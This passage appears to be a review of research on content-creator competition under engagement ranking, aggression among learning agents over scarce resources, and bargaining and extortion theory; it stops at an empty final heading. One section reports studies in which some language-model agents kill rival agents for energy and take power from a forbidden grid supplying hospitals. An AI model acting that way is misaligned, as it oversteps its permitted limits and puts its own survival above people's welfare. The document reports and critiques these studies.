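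Suppose that half of the users tolerate almost no tricks, the other half have t = 0.5, and a is still 1. A post with enough tricks to win the tolerant half repels the others, so each creator targets one group, choosing either with equal probability in equilibrium. The prize is now smaller, so creators invest less. One time in four, both target the tolerant users, and the other half find nothing they would accept. Average engagement is 0.41, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking, where one good post can win all users. With more types of user, the market splits further. In the paper's construction with N types, the average quality users consume is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking.

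A platform that sells advertising would therefore have a selfish reason to rank by quality, but it usually can't measure quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that occasional user feedback might serve as a rough measure.

### Models in which competition does little harm

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reaches a much more favourable result. In its model, creators choose what to post about. The platform scores each post's relevance to a user from 0 to 1 and shows the user the K most relevant posts. The user picks the post with the highest sum of relevance and a random term of scale β, which represents things the platform can't predict, such as the user's mood. Creators earn the benefit that users get from their posts, and making a post costs nothing.

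Competition can still go wrong here. If most users are sports fans and a few like travel, every creator may chase the sports fans and leave the travellers with nothing. To measure the damage, Yao and colleagues divide the best total benefit that a planner could achieve by the total benefit in the worst equilibrium. With b = e^(1/β) − 1, they prove that

best / worst < 1 + (b + K) ln((b + K)/K) / ((b + 1) ln(b + K))

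The right-hand side is never above 2, so competition eliminates at most half of the possible benefit. For long lists, the bound exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to 1/log K. The bound also applies to creators who learn by trial and error, provided that in the long run none of them would have done better by sticking to a single choice.

The improvement is slow when users' choices are predictable. At β = 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 50% with one post shown, 46% with five and 35% with a hundred. The limit falls at the 1/log K rate only once K is large compared with e^(1/β), about 22,000 here. At β = 1, where the unpredictable part of a user's taste is larger than the whole relevance scale, the limit is 28% with five posts. More choice helps because users can pick what suits them for reasons the platform can't see. These limits describe the worst case, but Yao and colleagues construct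 games that come close to them, so no much better general guarantee is possible.

Creators may also specialise. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024), each creator divides a fixed amount of content among several features (roughly, topics). Each time the platform shows a creator's post to a user, the creator earns a reward equal to the match between the content and that user's tastes. Under the paper's assumptions about those tastes, a creator at equilibrium puts everything into one topic. If each user cares about a single topic and the chance of being shown is proportional to the match, there is an equilibrium in which creators divide among topics in proportion to each topic's audience. For example, if 60%, 30% and 10% of users care about three different topics, a hundred creators would split 60, 30 and 10,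 and none could gain by switching topics.

Acharya and colleagues then vary how strongly the platform favours the best match, using a setting called temperature. If two posts match a user at 0.9 and 0.5, the platform shows the better one about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 60% at 1, and barely more than half at 100. In simulations with user tastes estimated from film ratings, creators all made the same content at the highest temperature and specialised as it fell, and users did best at the lowest temperature tested, 0.01. However, the outcome was less settled when the platform favoured the best match very strongly. The search for an equilibrium succeeded in all 360 runs at a temperature of 0.1, but in only 269 when the platform always showed the best match. Randomness has the opposite effect here to the one in the model by Yao and colleagues, because it comes from the platform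 and gives users a worse match with nothing in return.

### Whether the metric and the user agree

The two groups of results conflict less than they appear to, because they make different assumptions about what engagement measures. Acharya and colleagues define a user's benefit as engagement, so total creator earnings equal total user benefit. In the model by Yao and colleagues, creators likewise earn exactly what users gain. In both models, a creator can earn more from a given user only by serving that user better, and the remaining harm comes from creators crowding into the same topics. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, engagement also rises with something users dislike, and the harm disappears from the worked example when the platform ranks by quality.

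Yao and colleagues show that their guarantee fails if creators earn a fixed amount per view instead of the benefit they provide. The loss can then exceed half, and it has no upper limit when the feed shows one post or users' choices are perfectly predictable. Suppose that 100 casual users get 0.1 each from popular content, and that 40 enthusiasts get 1 each from specialist content and watch nothing else. Two creators can make popular content, but only one of them can make specialist content. If paid per view, that creator would earn 50 by sharing the casual audience or 40 by serving the enthusiasts, so it makes popular content and the total benefit is 10. If paid by benefit, it would earn 5 from popular content or 40 from specialist content, so it would make specialist content and the total benefit would be 50. Platforms use both kinds of payment.

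Creators who can't see the whole market may also fail to find a good outcome. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) simulates five creators and five users. The best outcome, which is also an equilibrium, is one creator per user. Creators who start close together and improve by small steps never reach it. Two end up competing for the user in the middle, and two users are left without a creator. The paper's remedy is to give poorly served users more weight in the ranking or in creators' pay.

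### Winner-take-all and softer rules

A platform also chooses how much more exposure first place gets than second. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) studies this choice when ranking depends on quality alone. The platform first sets the probability of showing the post at each rank, and creators then choose the quality of their posts. Higher quality takes more effort, which may rise faster or more slowly than quality.

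If the platform cares only about the quality of what users see, always showing the top-ranked post is best, regardless of how creators' costs change with quality. If it cares about the average quality of everything creators submit, always showing the top post is still best when each extra unit of quality costs less than the one before. When each extra unit costs more, the best rule never shows the lowest-ranked post and gives all the others an equal chance of being shown. If the platform values both aims, the best rule always excludes the lowest-ranked post, gives those in the middle equal chances, and gives the top post a chance at least as high as theirs.

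Their formulas give a sense of the trade-off. With ten creators and a cost equal to the square of quality:

| Rule | Average quality shown to users | Average quality of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Equal chances for all but the last | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With a hundred creators, the average post is about five times as good under the softer rule as under winner-take-all. This ratio keeps growing with the number of creators, so winner-take-all can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule if the goal is only to raise the average post's quality. The gap stays limited if the goal also gives some fixed weight to the quality of what users see. With many creators, the quality shown under winner-take-all stays near 0.67, while the average post's quality shrinks towards zero under every rule.

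This defence of winner-take-all assumes that the score measures quality. When the score also rewards tricks, favouring the top-ranked post more strongly gives creators more incentive to use them. In the first example, with tricks at 0.5 per unit, if the platform shows the top-ranked post half the time and a random one otherwise, creators stop investing in quality but also use fewer tricks, and the user's benefit rises from 0.08 to 0.42. If tricks are free, the same change doesn't help the user, because even a small reward for engagement leads creators to use as many tricks as they can.

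### What pushes creators towards tricks

Creators' use of tricks depends most directly on how much tricks add to the score relative to the effort they take. Immorlica and colleagues assume throughout that gaining engagement takes less effort through tricks than through quality. In their example, a unit of tricks and a unit of quality add equally to the score. If a unit of tricks took half as much effort as a unit of quality, a platform could remove the reason to use tricks by cutting their weight to less than half that of quality. If tricks took no effort, any positive weight would still reward them, and language models trained to write engaging posts could bring the effort closer to zero.

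Creators also use more tricks when users are more tolerant. With free tricks and two creators, the amount ranges from t × a to t × (a + 1), so doubling users' tolerance doubles the tricks and leaves users no better off. A higher baseline benefit a also lets creators use more tricks. In this example, going from two creators to ten slightly reduces the tricks in the post shown, from 1.67 to 1.53, because each creator has less chance of winning and invests less in the quality that makes tricks tolerable.

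None of these models includes deception of users. Even in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, users know how good a post is and how many tricks it contains before they open it, so they never end up worse off for opening it. Real clickbait works because people find this out only afterward. The models also hold users' tastes fixed, although a feed may change them over time, and leave out creators' reputations. Field experiments are needed to measure how much real creators respond to a change of metric.

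None of them includes a rival platform either, and the user's alternative has a fixed value. If that value rose by 0.5 in the example with free tricks, creators would have to cut their tricks by 0.5 to keep the user, and the user's total benefit would rise by 0.5. A better competitor would therefore restrain creators as well as the platform that ranks them. But if the alternative is another feed ranked by engagement, its value depends on what its own creators do, and these models can't predict where the two feeds would settle.

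## Learning agents in games over scarce resources

Equilibrium models of platforms and creators assume that every player already knows its best strategy. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues instead used agents that learn by trial and error to study how aggression changes with the conditions of a game.

### Gathering

Gathering takes place on a small two-dimensional grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back N_apple steps later. Agents can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Hitting a rival twice with the beam "tags" it, which earns no reward but removes the rival from the game for N_tagged steps.

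Both agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn to estimate the future reward from each available action. Each agent saw only the part of the grid around and ahead of it and could not reason about what the other was learning. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps at different values of N_apple and N_tagged, and compared how often they fired (the beam-use rate).

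Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less so where apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When beam use changed later, it almost always rose. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost". Higher values increased aggression, despite what the name might suggest, because a long removal hurts the agent that is hit and gives the agent that fired more time alone with the apples.

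The researchers also changed the agents themselves in both Gathering and Wolfpack, a hunting game in which the uncooperative choice is to catch the prey alone.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more beam use | more lone hunting |
| Larger batch of stored experience | less beam use | less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | more beam use | less lone hunting |

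Patient agents probably fire more because the extra apples from firing come later. In price-setting, patience can instead support collusion. The batch is the store of recent experience from which an agent learns. Leibo and colleagues compared batches of 100,000 steps with batches of a million. They think a larger batch helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim, because it contains more examples of the rival's behaviour.

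### When tagging pays

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how scarcity and removal time work together. Suppose two agents share s apples a step equally, and one alone can collect at most 0.5 a step. Aiming takes 5 steps, during which the shooter collects nothing. Tagging then pays if

N_tagged × (min(s, 0.5) − s/2) > 5 × s/2

The left side is what the shooter gains while the rival is away, and the right side is what it misses while aiming. With N_tagged = 15, the results are:

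| Apples per step, s | Gain from tagging | Cost of aiming | Does tagging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.7 | 2.25 | 1.75 | yes |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | no |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | no |

At s = 1.0, each agent already collects as much as it can, so removing its rival gains it nothing. Similarly, Leibo and colleagues found that even patient agents did not learn to tag in training when apples regrew very quickly. With a removal time of 15 steps, tagging stops being worthwhile at s = 0.75. Tripling the removal time raises that threshold to 0.9.

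Discounting also affects whether an agent gains by attacking its rival. At s = 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is worth 2.00 when the agent starts to aim, and the loss is 1.72. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain falls to 0.70 but the loss only to 1.43, so an impatient agent should leave its rival alone.

The calculation ignores retaliation. In Gathering, two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had no such time, so mutual defection (P) earned more reward than being the only cooperator (S). Leibo and colleagues measured these payoffs by pairing agents trained under harsh conditions with agents trained under mild ones and averaging their rewards. Most of the settings that formed a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Agents therefore had a second reason to fire,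 besides the extra apples, which was to avoid being the only cooperator.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

In Wolfpack, a catch rewards every wolf within a set distance of the prey. Agents hunted together more when that distance or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some learned to meet first and then chase the prey as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

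Both methods require a wolf to adjust its movements to its partner's, which hunting alone does not. In Gathering, an agent has to adjust to its rival to tag it, but hardly at all to pick apples. The larger network therefore helped cooperation in Wolfpack and aggression in Gathering.

Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes and did not separately measure how hard each behaviour was to learn, so they inferred their explanation from the result. The explanation is plausible, and it gives a reason to doubt any general claim that more capable agents will be more peaceful or more aggressive, because the effect would depend on which behaviour takes more skill.

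### When agents create the scarcity themselves

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples were left nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if at least five are nearby, a 5% chance if there are three or four, and a 1% chance if there are one or two. If there are none, the spot stays empty until the game resets after 1,000 steps. A single beam hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

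An agent training alone learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. Groups of agents went through three phases:

- For about the first 900 episodes, the agents picked apples as they came across them. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing.
- The agents then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map before it could recover. At the low point the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when acting at random.
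- From about episode 1,500, agents learned to tag rivals where apples were very scarce, and later also where they were more plentiful. The total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

The fighting caused the recovery by always keeping some agents out of the game, so fewer were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode. The rate of beam use is therefore a poor measure of harm to the group, although every hit reduces the number of apples its victim collects.

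Tagging was still a crude remedy. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent would tag. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents refrained. Such results also depend on when the agents are observed, since the same agents under the same rules would have looked peaceful at episode 800 and hostile at episode 3,000.

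Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one agent out of twelve. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock and collected more than they did. The other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. In another test every agent had a beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took most of the reward for a long time. On a map with one especially rich region, the others never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. Who gains from aggression therefore depends partly on how easily an agent can shut others out, even when the number of apples is the same.

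### Changing the reward in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) varied the reward in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, whereas changing scarcity, removal time or walls leaves the reward for an apple the same. They trained two deep Q-networks on Pong, a video game in which each player tries to hit a ball past the other. A player that misses the ball always gets −1, and the player that scores gets ρ, which the researchers varied from 1 to −1. The game is zero-sum at ρ = 1, but at ρ = −1 both players lose equally whenever the ball goes out, so they share an interest in keeping it in play.

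Tampuu and colleagues counted how often the ball bounced off the top or bottom wall on its way to the other player as a sign of aggressive play, since sharply angled shots are harder to return. Fully competitive agents averaged about one wall bounce per hit, while the average for fully cooperative agents fell towards zero as they learned to pass the ball straight across. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the upper edge of the screen and kept the ball going there, where a random move could displace them in only one direction.

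Angled shots stayed about equally common as the reward for scoring (ρ) fell from 1 to 0, and became rarer only once scoring carried a penalty. This is because a player who scores also avoids the risk of missing the ball later, so trying to score is the better choice as long as scoring isn't penalized.

When ρ is between 0 and −1, both players would do best to keep the ball in play indefinitely. But a player that expects the rally to fail anyway is better off scoring, because at ρ = −0.5 it then loses 0.5 instead of the 1 it would lose by conceding. At ρ = −0.75 the advantage of scoring is only 0.25, and the agents learned to cooperate, though in two of the ten test games they never settled into it.

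Reducing the reward for beating a rival may therefore change nothing until winning is penalized. It can also end the competition by leading agents to stop playing. At ρ = 0 and below, the agents avoided serving, and the ball came back into play only through their random actions, after about 400 steps. These results come from a single game, and an angled shot is a mild form of aggression.

### Selfish agents with newer algorithms

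Learning algorithms have improved since 2017, but self-interested agents still do badly in games of this kind. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on nine social dilemmas with PPO, a widely used method that limits how much each update can change an agent's policy. It also let agents share their rewards. In the table below, a sharing level of 0 means an agent is trained only on its own reward, and 1 means every other agent's reward counts as much as its own.

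| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

The figures are average returns, comparable only within a row. In Coins, each of two agents has a colour. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both take every coin they find, their joint reward averages zero per coin, because half the coins they take are the other agent's colour. If each takes only its own colour, their joint reward is 1 per coin. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, and purely selfish agents earned practically nothing.

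Harvest is based on the game by Perolat and colleagues. In the version with closed rooms, agents can defend a single entrance with a beam, yet selfish agents earned hardly more there than on the open map. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that aggression preserved the harvest, but apples in the newer game regrow with a probability of at most 2.5% per step, a quarter of the earlier maximum, and the group has seven agents instead of twelve. Guo and colleagues found that fewer than two apples remained on average when agents were selfish, compared with about 18 when they shared all rewards. They did not measure how often agents fired, so the selfish agents may have stopped using the beam or used it to no effect.

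To find out why agents defect, the researchers mixed agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on their own rewards. In Harvest, the motive was fear. An agent did better by holding back if everyone else did, but on the open map one defector was enough to do severe damage, typically by taking the last apple in a patch. In Clean Up, the motive was greed, since an agent gained by leaving the cleaning to others once enough of them were doing it. A credible assurance that others will cooperate might therefore help in Harvest, as in the Stag Hunt, but not in Clean Up.

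Full reward sharing was not always best. In Clean Up, the agents earned the most when they gave others' rewards half the weight of their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions produced a reward, and lets it benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### Scarcity and language-model agents

The agents in these games had no learned behavior before training, so their aggression came from the reward and the rules. An agent built on a language model already has tendencies from the text and feedback it was trained on. Researchers can place it in a similar game without further training and see whether scarcity has the same effect.

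In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic grid world in which agents gather food. They gave the agents no goal, but told them which actions were possible, including killing other agents to get their energy, and that an agent would die if its energy ran out. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent used 1 unit per step if it stayed still and 2 if it moved. A second version of the prompt added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

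| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
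| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have a genuine survival instinct and that larger models are more aggressive. The table gives limited support for either claim. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller models from the same developers. A single sentence in the prompt prevented most of GPT-4o's attacks, although the energy at stake was the same. This would be odd if the model had a fixed drive to survive, and it can be explained at least as well by the model following the kind of story the prompt suggests.

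The sample was also very small. The paper does not state the number of trials, but its percentages and standard deviations match six per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text contradicts its table about which prompt stopped the attacks.

More importantly, this test cannot show the effect of scarcity because it has no condition with plentiful food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sometimes attacked in a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, but the two setups differed in too many other ways to compare their attack rates.

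The motive for attacking also differs from the one in Gathering. With no food on the map, an agent gains nothing by excluding its rival. It attacks to take its rival's energy, which at best doubles the time it has left from about 20 steps to 40. Scarcity could affect this kind of robbery quite differently from exclusion.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) reports a better test of scarcity, based on 570 simulations with eleven language models. In each simulation, four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units from a grid described in the prompt as forbidden and as supplying hospitals and homes. In the scarce condition, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two conditions, they began with enough power to survive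 without taking any.

Scarcity substantially increased use of the forbidden grid in nearly half of the models, but models differed greatly under identical conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid, even when their survival was at risk, while some others used it repeatedly without needing to, in one case 36 times in a single simulation. Agents hardly ever gave each other power. Using the grid harms people outside the game rather than rival agents, so the result concerns willingness to harm in general more than competition.

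Language-model agents can also disadvantage one another by giving bad advice rather than attacking. In *The Energy Society* (2026), an agent stops operating once it uses up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each day the agents recommend actions to one another before choosing their own, and in the competitive version some recommendations served the adviser's own interests.

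Scarcity seems to push some language models towards harmful choices, but the model and the wording of the prompt matter at least as much. The attack rates in the two 2025 studies can't be applied to newer models.

### From grid worlds to markets

A grid world lets researchers change one condition at a time and record every shot, which is rarely possible with real companies. Experiments with Gathering show that agents can learn to attack rivals even when only apples earn a reward. They also show whether scarcity, patience and removal time make attacks more or less common, but not how large these effects would be in other settings. Nobody has worked out what removing a rival for 15 steps would correspond to in a market.

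Whether abundance discourages tagging at all may depend on details of the game. In the simplified calculation, it does so only because one agent can't collect more than 0.5 apples a step. Without that limit, the shooter would gain N_tagged × s/2 apples and lose 5 × s/2, so tagging would bring a net gain whenever the rival was removed for longer than the aiming took, however plentiful the apples were. Shops may face a similar limit, since one that drives out a competitor may not have room for all the competitor's customers. But an app can usually serve a rival's users at little extra cost, so growth in the total market might reduce rivalry between platforms less than Gathering suggests.

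Behaviour also depends on the opponents an agent meets in training. Tampuu and colleagues trained one Pong agent against the game's built-in opponent and another against a second learning agent. The first learned to exploit a weakness of the built-in opponent but lost on average to every new opponent. The agent trained against another learner beat it by 21 points to 2. Testing agents only with their training partners may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave with unfamiliar agents.

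Finally, an agent that fires the beam loses only time, whereas a company whose system behaves aggressively can lose customers or be fined. The trained agents also couldn't make offers or promises. Perolat and colleagues call their own model reductionist for this reason, since people who share a fishery or a pasture bargain with one another and take disputes to local officials.

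## When hard bargaining pays: theory and trained agents

Agents in a grid world can take apples or fire a beam, but they can't offer each other a deal. Bargaining, unlike firing a beam, needs the other side's consent, so a hard bargainer gets nothing unless the opponent finally agrees. When a seller would accept 60 and a buyer would pay 100, failing to agree loses them the whole surplus of 40. Holding out can still benefit a bargainer, and in some conditions it does so without putting the deal at risk.

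### Patience wins a larger share

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed bargaining between two sides with complete information about each other. One side proposes how to split a surplus of 1. The other either accepts or makes a counterproposal in the next round, and this can continue without a deadline. Delay makes a deal worth less to each side, because each multiplies next round's gains by its discount factor, δ1 or δ2.

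Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. Each side accepts an offer that matches what it would get by refusing, so the proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δ2 × y

y = 1 − δ1 × x

Substituting the second line into the first gives the first mover's share:

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.526 of the surplus, a slight advantage. If they are 0.95 and 0.8, the more patient side gets 0.833 if it moves first and 0.792 if it moves second. In the example with a surplus of 40, a patient buyer who moved first would pay 66.7, compared with 80 under an even split.

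Both sides can work out the result in advance, so they agree on the first offer and no deal is lost. If each round costs a fixed amount instead, the split becomes far more lopsided. Rubinstein found that a first mover with the lower cost takes everything, while one with the higher cost keeps only an amount equal to the other side's cost.

Parties that keep dealing with each other during the talks can be an exception, such as a supplier and a shop that still trade while they negotiate a new contract. Busch and Wen (1995) showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that sufficiently patient players may then delay agreement even though both are rational and fully informed.

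### Why deals fail

The usual explanations for a lost deal are that one side doesn't know the other's reservation value, or that someone has made it impossible to back down.

Suppose a seller has an item that costs it nothing and can make one final offer. The buyer values the item at 10 with probability p and at 4 otherwise, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller asks for 4, the buyer always accepts and the seller earns 4. If the seller asks for 10, only a buyer who values the item at 10 will accept, so the seller earns 10p on average, which is more than 4 whenever p is above 0.4.

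At p = 0.5, asking for 10 earns the seller 5 on average, 1 more than asking for 4. Buyers lose 3 on average, because those willing to pay 10 no longer keep a surplus of 6. Half of the negotiations end without a sale, although the buyer would have paid 4 for something that cost the seller nothing. At p = 0.3, the same profit-seeking seller asks for 4 and every negotiation ends in a sale.

The buyer also has to believe that the offer is final. If a keen buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 expected a price of 4 in the next round, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the buyer would pay no more than 4.6 now. The seller therefore gains if it cannot lower its price later, and a company can build that limit into its software.

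Bargainers who can commit to a position can still reach a deal if the commitments are brief and available to everyone. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both sides visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of possible rounds grows and the cost shrinks, the parties still divide the whole surplus, but the second mover gets the larger share. With discount factors of 0.9, the first mover gets 0.474 of the surplus, compared with 0.526 without commitment.

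In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) models two sides that simultaneously choose how tough to be, where more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. A side that expects most of the surplus has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to press harder. This leads bargainers in equal positions to split the surplus evenly. If one side is more risk-averse, it gets a smaller share.

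### A reputation for stubbornness

A bargainer can profit from seeming unable to back down, even when it could back down. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that each side has some probability of being obstinate. An obstinate bargainer demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Rational bargainers imitate obstinate ones, because revealing a willingness to accept less amounts to conceding. If the two demands add up to more than the surplus, a war of attrition follows, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

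Lecture notes by Levin (2006), also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, give a simplified version. Let a1 and a2 be the shares demanded and r1 and r2 the rates at which the two sides discount the future. Side 1 then yields at the rate

r2 × (1 − a1)/(a1 + a2 − 1)

This rate leaves side 2 indifferent between yielding and waiting. Suppose both sides demand 0.6 and discount at 0.1 per day. Side 2 would get 0.4 by yielding now, so it loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 by waiting a day. If side 1 yields first, side 2 gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. Side 2 is therefore indifferent when side 1 yields at a rate of 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 per day. The table applies the formula to higher demands, with z at 5%.

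| Share each side demands | Rate of yielding per day | Days until all rational bargainers have yielded | Payoff of a rational bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 15 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 90 | 0.20 |

Each would have received 0.5 if they had split the surplus at once. They lose the difference to delay, and they lose more as the demands rise.

A higher demand also weakens the side that makes it. If side 1 demands 0.6 and side 2 demands 0.8, then in equilibrium side 2 yields immediately with 78% probability. Side 1 can then expect 0.51 and side 2 only 0.40, no more than side 2 would get by demanding 0.6. Side 2 would get about 0.44 by demanding 0.5, provided that stubborn bargainers who demand 0.5 are equally common. A bargainer is stronger when its opponent is impatient and when its opponent has more reason to believe that the bargainer is stubborn.

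As obstinate bargainers become very rare, the delay disappears. Abreu and Gul show that the two sides' shares are then inversely proportional to their discount rates, provided many different stubborn demands are possible. A side that discounts four times as fast as the other gets a fifth of the surplus, so patience again decides the split, as in Rubinstein's model. A patient bargainer does better still if it alone can build a reputation. Levin notes that doubt about whether it is obstinate then tends to "take over" the game.

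Commitment pays as long as few opponents are also committed, because two sides that really are committed to incompatible demands never agree. With z at 5%, this happens in one negotiation out of 400. If half of the bargainers on each side were programs with fixed demands of this kind, a quarter of the talks would never end, and if all of them were, no talks would succeed.

### Extortion in a repeated game

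Parties that deal with each other again and again can bargain without making any offers, through how they treat each other. The mathematical physicist Freeman Dyson and the computer scientist William Press found an extreme form of this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players face the same choice between cooperating and defecting round after round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, use payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. They prove that one player can force the following relation between the two average scores, whatever the opponent does:

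own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

Here χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner earns three times as much above the mutual-defection payoff as its opponent. To enforce this, it needs to remember only the previous round. One such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the opponent defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the opponent cooperated
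- 0 after both defected

If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in 4. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 per round, and the opponent earns (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. If the opponent always defects, both soon end up defecting every round and earn 1 each. An opponent that cares only about its own score should therefore cooperate, even though cooperating more raises the extortioner's score by more than its own.

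Greed has a limit, because the opponent needs some reason to cooperate.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's best score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| without limit | 4.33 | 1.00 |

The fair case includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In numerical tests with a factor of 5, Press and Dyson let the opponent improve its score in small steps, and the opponent always ended up cooperating fully. They did not prove that this happens from every starting point.

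### Where extortion fails

Two such extortioners do badly together. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so once both defect, they keep defecting and earn 1 each. This makes extortion unstable in a population whose members copy successful strategies. If everyone extorts by a factor of 3, everyone earns 1, and a newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.91. Extortion can survive if the extortioners change their strategy more slowly than the players they exploit.

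An opponent may also refuse to give in. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes an unfair split and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Rejection makes sense if it might lead the extortioner to settle for less, but it achieves nothing against a program that nobody will ever adjust.

People often do reject such treatment. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. Half faced an extortionate program. The rest faced a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more on average than its partner. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.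 People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. Cutting cooperation by 10% against the harsher extortionate program cost a player about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

Extortion did pay in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where people played for longer and knew that the opponent was a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and extortion earned more. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since there is no point in punishing a machine that can't respond. It also suggests that people may yield to bargaining software where they would have punished a person.

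Power over the partner also helps. In one version of the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player could have a partner replaced. Players in this stronger position earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they did not, while the weaker players who faced extortion earned 16.1 cents. Without such an advantage, people's attempts to extort one another tend to fail. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium, and that in other games they only ended cooperation.

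### Training against a partner that gives in

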